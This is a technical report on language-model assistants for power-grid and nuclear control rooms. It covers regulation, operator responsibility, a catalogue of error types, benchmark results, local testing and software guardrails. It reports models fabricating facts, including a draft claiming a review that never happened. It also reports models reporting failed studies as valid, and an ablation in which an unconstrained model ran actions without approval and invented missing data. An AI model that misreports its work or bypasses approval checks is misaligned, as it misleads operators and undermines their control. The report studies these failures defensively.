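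A search tool that only leads staff to the official procedure will probably pass the screening without a full evaluation. The same software may get a different result if operators begin to follow its summary instead of the procedure, because the summary then changes how they perform the steps. A plant should therefore screen how people will use the tool, and repeat the screening when that use changes. A presidential order of May 2025 required the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale by November 2026, so the owner also has to check the current text of both rules.

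The NRC's current position on AI in operations has to be pieced together from these general rules and from research and discussion. *Me, Myself, and AI*, the NRC's description of a 2026 conference session, announced a discussion about preserving safety and rethinking the role of the "human-in-the-loop", the person who oversees the AI. The speakers included the agency's human factors staff, Idaho National Laboratory and a reactor vendor. The session did not add or relax any requirements. *Human Factors Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Applications for Nuclear Power Plants*, a paper from the same laboratory, reviews the regulatory landscape and identifies gaps in the research. For control-room changes that need review, NRC staff have an established human factors programme, NUREG-0711, which includes tests with operators.

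### The joint cybersecurity guidance

The most relevant international guidance is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published it in December 2025 with the FBI, the National Security Agency and security agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre, which also publishes the text, the guidance concentrates on machine learning, language models and AI agents because these raise more complex safety and security questions than older statistical methods.

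The agencies want companies to train staff to interpret and troubleshoot AI output and to avoid relying on it too heavily, according to SC Media's *CISA issues joint guidance on secure use of AI in OT systems*. Marcus Fowler, who heads the government business of the security vendor Darktrace, told the magazine that the guidance encourages caution about putting a language model first in safety decisions, citing unpredictability and limited explainability. This is a vendor's paraphrase of advisory guidance, but the caution is consistent with the projects described so far, which leave the decision to a person.

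The guidance's caution about models that make safety decisions leaves open how to treat models that only recommend them. If operators accept nearly every recommendation, the model makes most of the decisions in practice. To follow the guidance, a utility therefore has to know how often its operators disagree with the assistant, and whether they disagree when it is wrong.

### Two assistants compared

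Suppose a company plans two assistants. One searches procedures and shows the passages it finds, while the other recommends which breakers to open or close during an overload. In a nuclear plant, the second would instead recommend which valves or pumps to operate.

| Rule or guidance | Status | Searches procedures | Recommends switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: high-risk duties | Binding from 2 December 2027 | Probably none | Possibly all, if a designated critical entity uses it |
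| EU AI Act: AI literacy | Binding now | Measures to support staff knowledge | The same, fitted to the greater risk |
| NERC: certified operators | Binding now | No change | A certified operator decides and gives the instruction |
| NERC: information and cybersecurity | Binding now | Protect sensitive documents and check permissions | Also protect live data, and possibly treat the assistant as a critical cyber asset |
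| NRC: operator licences and plant changes | Binding, under revision | Screen the change; a full evaluation is unlikely | Screen the change; a full evaluation is likely if it affects a safety function |
| CISA and partners | Guidance | Train staff to interpret answers | Also keep safety decisions away from the model |

The EU entry for switching advice is uncertain because there are reasonable arguments on both sides. A provider could argue that the assistant only supports the operator, and that protective relays, which disconnect overloaded equipment automatically, work independently of it. But relieving an overload prevents damage to property, and the Commission's high-risk example refers to decisions about load distribution and grid stability. The cautious course is to plan for the high-risk duties unless the provider can explain in writing why they do not apply. Preparing unnecessarily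 takes some money and time, but a utility that wrongly assumes an exemption may have to withdraw a tool its operators depend on.

The lighter duties for a search assistant apply only while it remains one. If an update makes it answer "Open breaker 12" where it used to display the overload procedure, the company should repeat the whole assessment, even if the vendor calls the update an improvement to search.

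### Whether a named decision-maker settles responsibility

Companies often say the operator is responsible because the operator makes the final decision. There is a good case for this. In an emergency, there must be no dispute in the control room about who is in charge. A certified or licensed operator has the training and authority to act, and may have information that the software lacks, for example that a crew is still working near a line. Operators also have a reason to check decisions they must answer for, because they can lose their licence.

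The objection is that recording someone as responsible does not give them control. The operator in the earlier example has six minutes to assess an answer that takes eight minutes to check. That operator has to accept or reject the advice unchecked, and in either case the company can later say that a qualified human decided. The same holds for an operator who has enough time but sees only the assistant's conclusion, with no independent measurement to compare it with. Experiments with users, including operators, also show that people miss errors in automated advice even when they have the means to find them.

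Defenders of the named decision-maker can reasonably reply that an operator who cannot check an answer should ignore it and follow the ordinary procedure. Nuclear plants have a similar rule, which lets operators put the plant into a safe condition without fear of blame. But this works only if operators are really able to refuse the assistant's advice. If the company has cut the shift from three operators to two because the assistant saves time, the remaining two may be unable to do the work without it. If managers ask for an explanation each time an operator overrides the assistant, but never when an operator accepts its advice, operators will soon learn that accepting is easier.

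The law gives the objection some support, because Article 26 requires competence, training, authority and support as well as a named person. It does not mention time, although a utility could reasonably count time as part of the necessary support. In *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) argue that when AI systems plan and use tools, the outcomes often result from a combination of models, tools, policies and operators. Accountability, they argue, therefore requires traceable tool use, logs that nobody can alter unnoticed, a way for people to override the system, and clear boundaries of responsibility.

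To see where those boundaries might lie, suppose engineers have lowered a line's limit from 1,000 MW to 900 MW after finding a damaged joint. The assistant retrieves last year's document and answers that the limit is still 1,000 MW. The operator lets the flow rise to 960 MW, about 7 per cent above the true limit, and the joint fails.

If the control-room display showed the new limit and the operator had two minutes to look at it, the operator missed a check that was possible and part of the job. The person who should have replaced the old document is also at fault. If the display took its limit from the same outdated document, no operator could have found the error by looking at the display. The owner of the document and the manager who approved the task without an independent source for the check are then responsible. If the vendor's software ignored the revision date that the utility had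 entered correctly, the vendor is also responsible, at least to the extent that the contract allows.

The operator gave the instruction in all three cases, so naming the operator shows who made the decision but not who caused the error or could have prevented it. Before putting the assistant into use, a company can divide these responsibilities in writing. One named person keeps the documents current, another approves changes to the model, and a manager confirms that each shift has the staff and time to check answers. Before approving a task for the assistant, that manager should sign a statement that an ordinary operator on an ordinary night shift could catch the worst plausible error in time to reject the advice.

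## Finding out how and how often the assistant is wrong

Before a manager can sign such a statement, someone has to find out what kinds of wrong answers the assistant gives and how often. The usual word, "hallucination", is too broad to help because operators need different checks for different errors. A made-up clause and a genuine clause from last year's procedure can lead to the same wrong switching order, but an operator can catch the made-up clause by opening the document and the outdated one by checking its revision number. Published tests give a rough idea of how common such errors are, but they mostly used exam papers, invented grids and licensing documents, so a utility also has to test its own assistant on its own questions.

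### Eight kinds of wrong answer

| Kind of error | Control-room example | Visible sign | Check that catches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated content | "Procedure 114 allows a 10 per cent overload for 30 minutes", when it has no such clause | Sometimes a reference that leads nowhere | Open the document and find the sentence |
| Superseded procedure | "Line 1 may carry 1,000 MW", after engineers lowered the limit to 900 MW | An old revision date, if the answer includes one | Compare the revision number with the official register |
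| Wrong equipment | The operator asks about breaker 12 at Northfield and gets the status of breaker 12 at Northfield East | A slightly different name | Match the full identifier against the network diagram |
| Wrong unit, sign or time | "300 MW is flowing towards the city", when the meter counts flow away from the city as positive | Usually none | Read the same value on the control display, with its unit, direction and time |
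| Missing data reported as "no violation" | "No overloads found", after the solver failed on 300 of 9,000 cases | A low count of completed cases, if the answer includes one | Compare cases completed with cases requested, and look for missing measurements |
| Omitted precondition or caution | "Open breaker 12", without the note that transformer 2 must be in service | None | Read the whole step and the notes before it |
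| Agreement with a mistaken premise | "Line 2 is back, so can we take out line 3?" "Yes", while line 2 is still out | The answer repeats the premise without a measurement | Look up the state of line 2 |
| Different answers to a reworded question | "Is line 1 safe if line 2 trips?" "Yes." "Would losing line 2 overload line 1?" "Yes." | None in a single answer | Run the solver; in testing, ask every question in several wordings |

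The operator can see several of these signs only if the assistant displays a revision date, a timestamp or a count of cases. To spot the rest, the operator needs a source outside the answer.

Most of these errors have turned up in trials. Mapes, Al Rashdan and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Interpret Technical Specifications*, tested language models at Idaho National Laboratory on the documents a nuclear plant needs when it applies to raise its power. One model had to explain how a spray system affects pressure in the containment, the building around the reactor, after an "MSLB" (main steam-line break). It expanded the abbreviation to "Minor Stationary Leak" but still answered correctly that the sprays lower the pressure. In another case, a model gave the correct design pressure but cited a table that did not contain it, because the plant's own report pointed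 to the wrong table.

A more worrying fabrication appeared when the researchers had a model draft part of an application for the Farley plant. The draft gave a coolant temperature of 553.8°F instead of 541.1°F and used the wrong edition of an engineering code. It also claimed that someone had reviewed the existing design for the power increase, when nobody had. The control-room equivalent would be an assistant saying "I repeated the contingency study and found no overloads" when no study had run. An operator could find that error only by checking the solver's log, however closely they read the answer.

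In *Human-Supervised Artificial Intelligence Researchers in Electric Power Systems*, a review from the research institute of China Southern Power Grid, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe further sources of error that are specific to grids. A search may return a standard for the wrong region or voltage level, and a workflow may mix units or ignore a solver's warnings. They also point out that a power-flow study cannot show whether the grid stays stable after a disturbance, so "no violation" can be a correct report of the study but a wrong answer to the operator's question.

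### Tests on nuclear questions

Mapes and colleagues asked five models from early 2025 six questions about the peak design pressure of the containment at 11 American reactors. Three models got two of the six right, one got four, and one got all six. When the researchers added "in psig", the unit the plants already use for this pressure, to the question about the Braidwood plant, the best model answered wrongly. That model also took about eight minutes per question. Even its perfect score is weak evidence of reliability, since a model that gets four in ten questions wrong would still get six in a row right about one time in twenty.

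The same team ran a larger test with 450 questions about a licence application. No model averaged more than 60 points out of 100, though the team could not include the strongest models of the time. A language model wrote the questions and another graded the answers, so the scores are better for comparing models than for estimating an error rate.

Newer models made fewer errors with numbers in a small comparison at the same laboratory. Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, had three systems write one section of a reactor safety document from the same sources. A tool that used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, gave the containment's leak limit as 10,500 cubic centimetres per second, but the limit in the design document is 5,500. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got the number right. However, GPT-5.2 left out the reactor protection system,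 which shuts the reactor down automatically. A reviewer may find that omission harder to notice than a wrong number.

*Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (Hwang, Lee and Alam, 2026) reports the largest test in the nuclear field. The test used 14 real papers, with 697 four-choice questions in total, from the fundamentals exam that American reactor operators used to take. The researchers chose an open model that a plant could run on one workstation without a network connection. It answered 51.9 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 25 per cent for guessing, and passed none of the papers, which have a pass mark of 80 per cent. After further training on other exam questions, and with retrieval from engineering handbooks, it reached 79.8 per cent and passed eight papers.

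This is a large improvement, but the exam covers physics and components and leaves out the site-specific rules, technical specifications and emergency procedures that an operator would most want to look up. *NuclearQAv2* (2026), another set of nuclear questions, reports that many models do well on facts but considerably worse on calculations and concepts.

### Tests on grid questions

*PS-HalluBench* (Chowdhury, Rahman and Li, 2026) has the questions closest to those a grid operator might ask. It tests ten models on 200 questions written by hand, 40 in each of five categories. The models had no retrieval, solver or other tool. The table shows the share of correct answers.

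| What the question tests | Ten models together | GPT-5.4, the best of them |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating quantities and finding the best option | 31.0% | 60.0% |
| Knowing what connects to what | 30.0% | 70.0% |
| Finding violated limits | 21.8% | 62.5% |
| Recognising a mistaken premise | 55.3% | 87.5% |
| Recognising whether there is enough information | 58.8% | 87.5% |
| All questions | 39.4% | 73.5% |

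The low scores on violated limits indicate what to expect if an assistant skips the solver. An assistant that uses a working solver may be wrong less often. The best model was wrong on 15 of the 40 questions about violated limits. With so few questions in a category, a score can easily be 15 percentage points too high or too low.

The last category, unanswerable questions, is relevant to missing data. One question gives the voltage magnitudes at the two ends of a line and asks which way active power flows. These figures are not enough to tell, because the direction depends on the voltage angles. Together, the ten models handled 41.4 per cent of the unanswerable questions correctly, compared with 77.9 per cent of the answerable ones. Chowdhury and colleagues did not instruct the models to decline when information was missing. A utility can add this instruction, but Mapes and colleagues told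 their model to reply "I don't know" when unsure, and it sometimes answered anyway.

Assistants that can use tools also give wrong answers. *PowerBench* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on an artificial archive of 761 devices, with two years of hourly measurements and nearly 25,000 reports. For each of 300 questions, a model had up to 50 tool calls and 300 seconds to search the archive. A typical task was to find an inspection report, identify the measurement flagged in it and work out how that measurement changed afterwards. The best model scored 74.2 per cent. Simple look-ups should go better, because these tasks have several steps and an error in any of them can lead to a wrong answer.

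### A trial with live measurements

In *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors*, Lim, Liu and colleagues (2025) connected GPT-4o to a laboratory installation at Texas A&M University that imitates a small reactor with electric heaters and three fluid loops. They gave the model 31 live measurements and a digital twin's forecast for a planned power increase, then asked it to analyse the current state, forecast the next one and point out any risks.

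The one answer published in full copies the numbers correctly and recommends a gradual increase, but it has two weaknesses that matter to an operator. First, it repeats the twin's forecast of 5.33 kilowatts of heating power, although the true value was 5.00, so the advice includes the twin's error of almost 7 per cent. Second, it compares the installation's current temperatures with those forecast for after the increase and concludes that the heaters "are not operating at the required power level", although the installation was idle, as intended. An operator who believed this might look for a fault in working equipment.

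Lim and colleagues also report that the model flagged deliberately faulty readings, such as negative flows. They do not give the number of attempts or misses, so the trial provides no error rate.

### What general tests can add

The models in these trials are no longer the newest. A vendor may offer figures from a general test of a newer model, such as how often it guesses when it does not know a fact. That rate is of little use for estimating the number of wrong answers unless the model's accuracy is also known.

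A model that answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 60 per cent of the other 20 gives 12 wrong answers. A model that answers only 50 correctly but guesses wrongly on 10 per cent of the rest gives five. Neither figure shows how often an assistant would be wrong in a control room, because such a test measures what a model remembers, whereas the assistant should take its facts from procedures and measurements.

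A test that asks each question only once also does not show whether the model would answer correctly again. The best model in the containment test failed on Braidwood after the researchers added two words.

### What retrieval corrects and what it leaves

Retrieval helps most when the model lacks a fact that someone has written down. When Chowdhury and colleagues repeated their 40 questions about network connections and gave GPT-5.4 verified data on the networks, correct answers rose from 28 to 39. Most of the gain came on questions where the model had previously relied on its memory of standard test grids. The researchers supplied the right data themselves, so the experiment tested how well the model reads the data but did not test whether a search program would find it.

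Finding the right page can be the harder part. Mapes and colleagues asked whether the "CSS" limits the pressure in the containment. The search missed the relevant page, which spells out "containment spray system", and the model answered from its training. The answer happened to be right, but an operator who assumed that every answer came from the plant's documents would not have known that it had no source. Even when the question spelled out the name, the search missed the page among some 7,000.

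Poor search results can make a good model worse. On the 450 licensing questions, the laboratory's strongest model scored 58.7 without retrieval, 52.7 with a simple word-matching search and 46.3 with FERMI, Atomic Canyon's search model for nuclear documents. A much smaller model improved from 32.9 without retrieval to 43.9 with word matching and 41.3 with FERMI. Irrelevant passages probably led the stronger model away from answers it would otherwise have got right, though the experiment did not test this. FERMI scored lower than word matching with all three models tested, which is another reason not to rely on a vendor's general claim of better accuracy.

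Search programs also divide documents into short passages, and a caution can end up in a different passage from the step it applies to. If "Do not open breaker 12 while transformer 2 is out" ends one passage and the switching steps begin the next, the model may receive only the steps. Sinha Roy and colleagues varied how their document tool divided documents and retrieved passages. When neighbouring passages did not overlap, the tool's text omitted some required topics, and when the tool retrieved no neighbouring passages, the text became more generic. Very long passages caused repetition. Settings that work for one model may not suit another. In the exam study by Hwang and colleagues, passages that followed the handbooks' own sections worked better before the extra training, and passages of fixed length worked better after it.

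Document search cannot prevent all errors. It cannot detect that a substation has stopped sending measurements, and it will retrieve an outdated procedure as readily as the current one if both are in the store. It also does not perform calculations. In a separate experiment, Chowdhury and colleagues had GPT-5.4 choose where to connect small generators. On its own, the model found the best locations in 20 per cent of cases. It found them in 70 per cent when it could send proposals to a solver and revise them over five rounds, but the process with the solver took more than seven minutes for a typical case. A simple fixed rule combined with the same solver found the best locations in 55 per cent of cases in a fraction of a second, although when it missed them, its choices were worse.

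### Building a local test set

A utility can test the assistant on its own questions before any operator sees it. Two hundred questions are a reasonable start:

- 120 ordinary questions from shift logs, emails and phone calls, with the abbreviations and spelling mistakes left in;
- 30 questions with a trap in the documents, such as two revisions with different limits, two breakers with similar names, or a caution on the page before the step;
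- 30 questions that the available information cannot answer, including some where a measurement is missing or the solver has failed;
- 20 questions with a mistaken premise.

The set also needs near misses, such as the events Wang and colleagues put into their data that come close to breaking a rule without breaking it. In a grid test, one line might carry 99 per cent of its limit and another 101 per cent. Similarly, each unanswerable question should have a similar but answerable one among the ordinary questions, so that an assistant cannot score well by declining everything.

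The test should run on a dated copy of the live document store. The copy should keep any old revisions, because removing them would hide the errors they cause. For live data, the team can save measurements from a particular minute so that every version of the assistant is tested on the same grid conditions.

Two experts then separately write the correct answer to each question and compare their versions. The answer should include the source, the unit and any caution that the assistant must mention. If the experts disagree, the question or the procedure may be unclear, and the utility will want to know about an unclear procedure before an assistant starts quoting it. Two people should also grade the responses without knowing which assistant produced them. Chowdhury and colleagues did this with 2,000 responses and initially disagreed on only 43.

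To test consistency, the team words each question in three ways and asks each version twice. *Role of Uncertainty Quantification in the Explainability of Large Language Models*, a conference paper from Idaho National Laboratory, notes that even an identical prompt can produce different responses. A question counts as correct only if all six responses are correct. If each response has a 97 per cent chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance of six correct responses is

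0.97⁶ ≈ 0.83, or 83 per cent.

In practice, errors tend to fall on the same questions, so the result should lie between 83 and 97 per cent. The whole test produces 200 × 6 = 1,200 responses. At two minutes per response, each grader needs 40 hours, a modest effort compared with the consequences of a wrong switching order.

The vendor should not see the test questions, because a model trained or adjusted on them would score too well. Hwang and colleagues removed 711 practice questions from their training material because the wording matched exam questions. Atomic Canyon and Idaho National Laboratory plan to release public tests for nuclear assistants, according to NEI Magazine. These may help a plant choose a product, but they cannot include the plant's own procedures.

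### Weighting errors by consequence

An accuracy score counts all errors equally. A utility can instead weight each wrong answer by the harm it could do: 1 if the operator would lose a few minutes, 10 if a planned outage would slip or a study would need repeating, and 100 if someone might overload equipment or endanger a crew. If the six responses to a question differ, the utility scores the worst one.

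| Result | Weight | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 190 | 180 |
| Minor error | 1 | 4 | 17 |
| Moderate error | 10 | 2 | 3 |
| Severe error | 100 | 4 | 0 |
| Accuracy | | 95% | 90% |
| Weighted total | | 424 | 47 |

Assistant A is more accurate than Assistant B, which makes twice as many errors, but A's error total is nine times as high when errors are weighted by severity. Most of B's errors are responses such as "I cannot find this", after which the operator goes back to the manual. A rarely declines to answer, and its four severe errors include reporting "No overloads found" for a study that never finished.

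The weights are judgements, so the team should check whether other reasonable values would reverse the ranking. Here they would not, because Assistant A scores worse whenever a severe error counts for at least as much as a moderate one and at least five times as much as a minor one.

Chance is a bigger concern. Suppose that only 60 of the 200 questions could lead to a severe error. Assistant B made none, but that does not prove its rate is zero. When a test of *n* independent questions finds no error, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, with 95 per cent confidence. For assistant B, this is

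3 ÷ 60 = 5 per cent,

not far below the 4 ÷ 60 ≈ 7 per cent that the test found for assistant A. To bring the upper limit down to 1 per cent, the utility would need 300 questions of this kind without a severe error. It is therefore better to add dangerous questions to the set than more easy ones.

An assistant can have a low total and still be unacceptable. The team should take every severe wrong answer to the person named to check that task and ask how they would have caught it in time. If that person has no convincing reply, the utility should withdraw or narrow the task, even if the average is good. Otherwise, the team should add the wrong answer to the errors it seeds in the later tests with operators.

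## Building limits into the software

Conventional software can stop some of these wrong answers before an operator sees them. Several research groups have built assistants in which the language model interprets the question, chooses a program to run and explains the result, while conventional programs do the calculations and limit the actions the model can trigger. In *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026) add the rule that the assistant reports a number only if a trusted tool produced it and the result passed an explicit check.

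Rojas and colleagues compared models with and without a solver on standard test grids, changing the loads at random so that the models could not recall known solutions. On a grid with 118 buses, the points where lines and equipment connect, Claude Opus 4.7 misjudged the flow on a line by an average of 68 MW without the solver and less than 0.01 MW with it. The solver accounts for this accuracy, as they acknowledge. The test shows that the model passed on the solver's results without corrupting them.

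A "trusted" tool here is one that has explicit assumptions and gives results that other software can check, for instance against voltage limits. It can still be wrong. Some questions have no such tool. Software can check that a wind forecast lies between zero and the turbines' maximum output, but no solver can confirm the forecast in advance.

A design can also follow the rule only in part. In the laboratory installation that imitates a small reactor, Lim and colleagues have ordinary programs calculate the total power and the average heater temperature. But in one of their sample questions, the user asks the model to "advise if it is safe to increase reactor power". In its answer, the model adds its own safety verdict to the programs' figures. An ordinary program could also produce that verdict by comparing the figures with the installation's limits.

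### One question, from typing to answer

*A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) describes an assistant for a transmission control room that puts a layer of checks between the model and the grid tools. Suppose an operator is monitoring the two parallel lines from the N-1 example, each carrying 700 MW with a limit of 1,000 MW. Shortly after six in the evening, the operator types, "Does losing line 2 overload line 1 at 18:00?"

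The model can output only a request to run a tool or a final reply. Here it requests the line-outage simulation, with "line 2", the date and "18:00" as arguments. The software reads this request as data and never executes it as code.

Next, the software checks whether the tool is on a list of nine permitted ones. These tools retrieve data and notifications, describe the network, run simulations and start forecasts. If the model had asked for a tool called "open breaker", the software would have rejected the request because no such tool is on the list.

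The software then checks the arguments. It rejects a line that does not exist or an impossible time such as 25:00. It cannot reject line 3 or 17:00 when they are wrong for the question, because both are valid arguments. It also skips repeated calls and allows at most five steps per question, so the model cannot keep calling tools indefinitely.

Mylonas and colleagues class the line-outage simulation as a tool with side effects, although it moves no equipment. The software therefore suspends the request and asks the operator to approve it in a separate prompt. Typing "yes" into the conversation has no effect. The approval is a single-use digital token that expires after five minutes by default and is valid only for that user, session, tool and set of arguments. If the model changed "line 2" to "line 3" after the approval, the token would no longer match.

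After approval, the solver removes line 2 from the model of the grid and recalculates the flows. Line 1 now carries 1,400 MW. A fixed routine condenses the full results into a few labelled facts. Fact F1, for example, might be "loading of line 1, 140 per cent, 18:00, from the line-outage simulation".

The model receives these facts and writes a sentence with the label in place of the number: "Yes, losing line 2 would load line 1 to F1 of its limit." The software replaces the label with the value. It also prints the value below the sentence with its unit, time and source, followed by the name of the tool and the arguments it used. If the model writes a number itself, the software withholds the whole text and shows a fixed summary of the results. Every step goes into the audit record.

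This method stops the model from altering the number, but the model still chooses the word "Yes". It could write "No, line 1 stays within its limit" beside a genuine figure of 140 per cent. A utility can prevent this error by having the software compare the flow with the limit and insert the verdict too.

Rojas and colleagues instead compare each number in the finished text with the solver's value and accept small differences, for example 1 per cent for line flows. This tolerance is too generous near a limit. If the solver calculates 1,004 MW on a line with a limit of 1,000 MW, a reported 995 MW would pass the check and hide the overload. Inserting the solver's value directly into the text avoids the problem.

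### When data are missing or the solver fails

When a measurement is missing, Mylonas and colleagues' software leaves the value missing and reports that the state of the grid is incomplete. If a program instead treated a missing 18:00 measurement from a large power plant as zero, the solver would calculate flows for a grid in which the plant is switched off, and the result would look like any other.

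A power-flow solver approaches its answer in repeated steps and sometimes fails to converge, which means it never settles on a solution. The software then reports the assessment as unavailable, because a count of zero overloads from a failed solver is not evidence that the grid is safe. If the solver assessed only some of the equipment, the software states that the count covers only that equipment. Rojas and colleagues think the most damaging kind of error is when the assistant reports a failed calculation as valid, and they recommend that developers count these errors separately. When a calculation fails, the assistant should state the failure and its cause, and give no number.

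A utility should set the threshold for "incomplete" data separately for each type of question. When an operator asks about a series of measurements, Mylonas and colleagues' software replaces the answer with a diagnostic message if fewer than half the expected values are present. A day with 13 of its 24 hourly values still produces an answer, with a warning about data quality. That may be acceptable for a rough average, but it is unsuitable for a daily peak because the missing hours could include the evening when the peak occurred.

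Some assistants try again when a study fails. *GridMind* (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025) describes a prototype from Argonne, a US national laboratory, that can adjust the solver's tolerances, switch to another algorithm or ask the user for clarification. Retrying can rescue a study that failed for a trivial reason. But a looser tolerance also lets a poorer solution count as a success, so the answer should list what changed between attempts. Meng and colleagues advise keeping the solver's logs and failure records for human review, and warn that reporting only successful runs makes an assistant look more reliable than it is.

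One of GridMind's sample sessions shows that a message of success from the solver is not enough. On a test grid with 118 buses, the solver reported that it had converged. The total load was 4,242 MW, but the total generation was only 3,868.4 MW. Generation has to cover the load and the losses in the lines, so

4,242 MW − 3,868.4 MW = 373.6 MW,

or almost 9 per cent of the load, had no source. The model noticed this and advised the user to check the data, which a simple template might not have done. Nevertheless, GridMind went on to simulate 186 outages from the same starting point and concluded that the grid had "robust thermal margins". Jin and colleagues describe a check on the power balance with a very small tolerance, but it did not stop this session. In a control room, software should refuse to start the outage study until someone has resolved the imbalance.

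The operator also needs a fallback. Al-Refai and colleagues recommend that a system detect when it has left the conditions it was designed for and switch to a safe fallback. For the question about line 2, the obvious fallback is the ordinary contingency display, which the assistant's screen can open directly.

### The test on a model of the Greek grid

Mylonas and colleagues provide the most detailed test of such checks. They used a model of the Greek transmission network with 35 buses and 46 lines, together with historical measurements. Their 118 tasks ranged from finding the day's highest load to simulating outages, and included malformed requests, missing data and failed services. The assistant attempted each task five times, for a total of 590 runs. It used Mistral-Nemo, a small language model that runs on a utility's own computers.

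After each run, a program inspected the audit record for four rules:

1. Only permitted tools run.
2. No request exceeds the step limit.
3. No tool with side effects runs without approval.
4. Every number in the results comes from the software's own data or from the arguments of the tool calls.

All four rules held in all 590 runs, and also in the tests with hostile inputs. The model chose the right tools and arguments in 96.5 per cent of the runs that tested this, and the assistant completed 93.7 per cent of all tasks.

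The gap between the perfect record on the rules and the lower success rate matters to operators because an answer can obey every rule and still be wrong. In 11 runs, the model picked the wrong tool or arguments. Five used a similar but wrong data series, such as solar generation instead of wind. Two began on the wrong day, and one returned the wrong number of notifications. The other three ran a power-flow simulation for the neighbouring hour, an error made in one in 20 of the 60 runs of this type. An operator who asked about 18:00 could therefore get a correctly calculated answer for 17:00. The software prints the simulated hour next to the result, so anyone who reads the label can see the error.

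Mylonas and colleagues then removed the whole layer and ran the tasks three times with the same model. All 45 runs that required approval went ahead unapproved. Only 39.2 per cent of the answers had fully supported numbers, and the model made up values for all 30 requests for missing data.

The first result follows from the set-up, since nothing was left to request approval. It confirms that the model does not limit its own actions. The figure of 39.2 per cent is more informative, but it reflects the loss of several protections at once. To separate their effects, the researchers also switched off individual checks and ran the tasks that relied on them.

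| Check removed | Cases tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Argument check | 36 malformed requests | 18 reached execution |
| List of permitted tools | 9 attempts to use an unlisted tool | All 9 got through, then failed because no such tool existed |
| Approval step | 45 requests that needed approval | All 45 ran without it |
| Step limit | 78 runs | 33 exceeded five steps, and one made 14 calls |
| Output check | 132 numerical answers | 1 had an unsupported number |
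| Fixed summaries | 132 numerical answers | None had an unsupported number, but the output check withheld 60 drafts |
| Output check and fixed summaries | 132 numerical answers | 9 had unsupported numbers |

The last three rows show how two checks can support each other. When the model received a short summary with labelled facts, it rarely typed a number itself, so the output check had little to stop. When it received raw results, it broke the rule in almost half its drafts, and the output check stopped all of them. A developer who saw only the fifth row might drop the output check as unnecessary, leaving the system without it if someone later changed the summaries.

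The rules also held when Mylonas and colleagues repeated the tasks with three other models. There were no failures in 1,416 runs across all four models, though a small failure rate is still possible. Task success varied between models, from 89.8 to 94.1 per cent. A utility that replaces its model should therefore expect a change in how often the assistant is right, but can keep the same limits on what the assistant may do. The checks took 12 to 16 milliseconds, compared with about two seconds for a typical request.

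### What the Greek study leaves open

A script, not an operator, approved the proposals, so the study shows that the software waits for approval but not that approval catches mistakes. In 3 of 60 proposals, the model proposed simulating the loss of one line when the task specified two. The software held these proposals for approval like any others. If an operator had approved one without noticing the missing line, the simulation would have made the grid look healthier than it would be after losing both lines.

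The model still writes the text around the numbers. The researchers checked whether answers presented the required facts, but the software does not check each explanation or recommendation before an operator reads it.

None of the nine tools can switch real equipment. The approval step applied to simulations and forecasts, where a mistake wastes time or misleads someone. The study provides no evidence about an assistant connected to breakers. Software for such an assistant would also have to handle lost signals and equipment that fails to move.

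The grid model is approximate too. The software takes the measured total load for the hour and divides it equally among 20 points on the network. If the total were 6,000 MW, each point would receive 300 MW, whether it represented a large city or a thinly populated region. This is adequate for testing whether the assistant reports the solver's results faithfully. But the results can be wrong about the real grid even when their origin is fully recorded, so they are not adequate for deciding whether a particular line in Greece would overload.

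Mylonas and colleagues plan to compare operators with and without the assistant in a simulated control room and measure whether they notice answers from the wrong source.

### Designing the approval step

Rojas and colleagues distinguish read tools, which retrieve or calculate something, from write tools, which change something outside the assistant, such as a schedule or the state of a breaker. They recommend approval or similar safeguards for write tools, though software cannot ensure that people read what they approve. By this standard, an outage study that changes nothing outside the assistant could run without waiting for approval. Asking for approval anyway makes a harmless study look like a switching operation, which is also the problem with SEA-IT's yes-or-no offers.

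The software should also build the approval prompt from the arguments it is about to execute, not from the model's description of them. In the Greek study's two-line task, a model might write "I will simulate the loss of both lines" but include only one line in its request. An operator who relied on that sentence would be approving a different study from the one the software runs. A prompt that lists "Lines removed: line 2" gives the operator a chance to see the omission.

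An approval can also become outdated. The five-minute token is tied to the action but not to the state of the grid. Suppose an assistant proposes at 18:05 to open breaker 12, a neighbouring line trips at 18:07, and the operator approves at 18:08. The token is still valid, but the study behind the proposal predates the trip. Before executing a write tool, the software should therefore repeat the study with current measurements and cancel the approval if the result has changed materially. A delay of a few seconds is short compared with the time needed to reverse a wrong switching operation.

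### Leaving the ranking to the model

GridMind also obtains its numbers from a solver, and all six models in Jin and colleagues' test found correct solutions to a scheduling problem on the 118-bus grid. The researchers then asked for the five most critical lines, meaning those whose loss would do the most harm. Five models named the same lines and reported a worst overload of 137 per cent, but GPT-5 Mini named one different line and reported 165 per cent.

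Jin and colleagues attribute the difference to the models. Either GPT-5 Mini was wrong or the other five had missed a more serious case, and the test does not show which. The disagreement arose because GridMind lets the model weigh overloads, low voltages and lost load against each other when ranking the outages. Argonne National Laboratory's *GridMind* quotes the computational mathematician Kibaek Kim as saying that all numerical results and recommendations come from "trusted, tested tools". That description fits the individual calculations but not the ranking. Conventional contingency software can sort the same cases by a fixed formula, so operators can argue about the formula once instead of about each answer.

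### Letting the model write the program

*PFAgent* (She, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the model more freedom. For each question, the model writes a short program for a grid simulator to run, so it can attempt studies for which nobody has prepared a tool. Before the program runs, software checks whether its syntax is valid, whether it loads the right grid and whether it refers to equipment correctly. If the program fails, the user can ask a separate model to repair it, and the software can repeat this until the program runs or the attempts run out.

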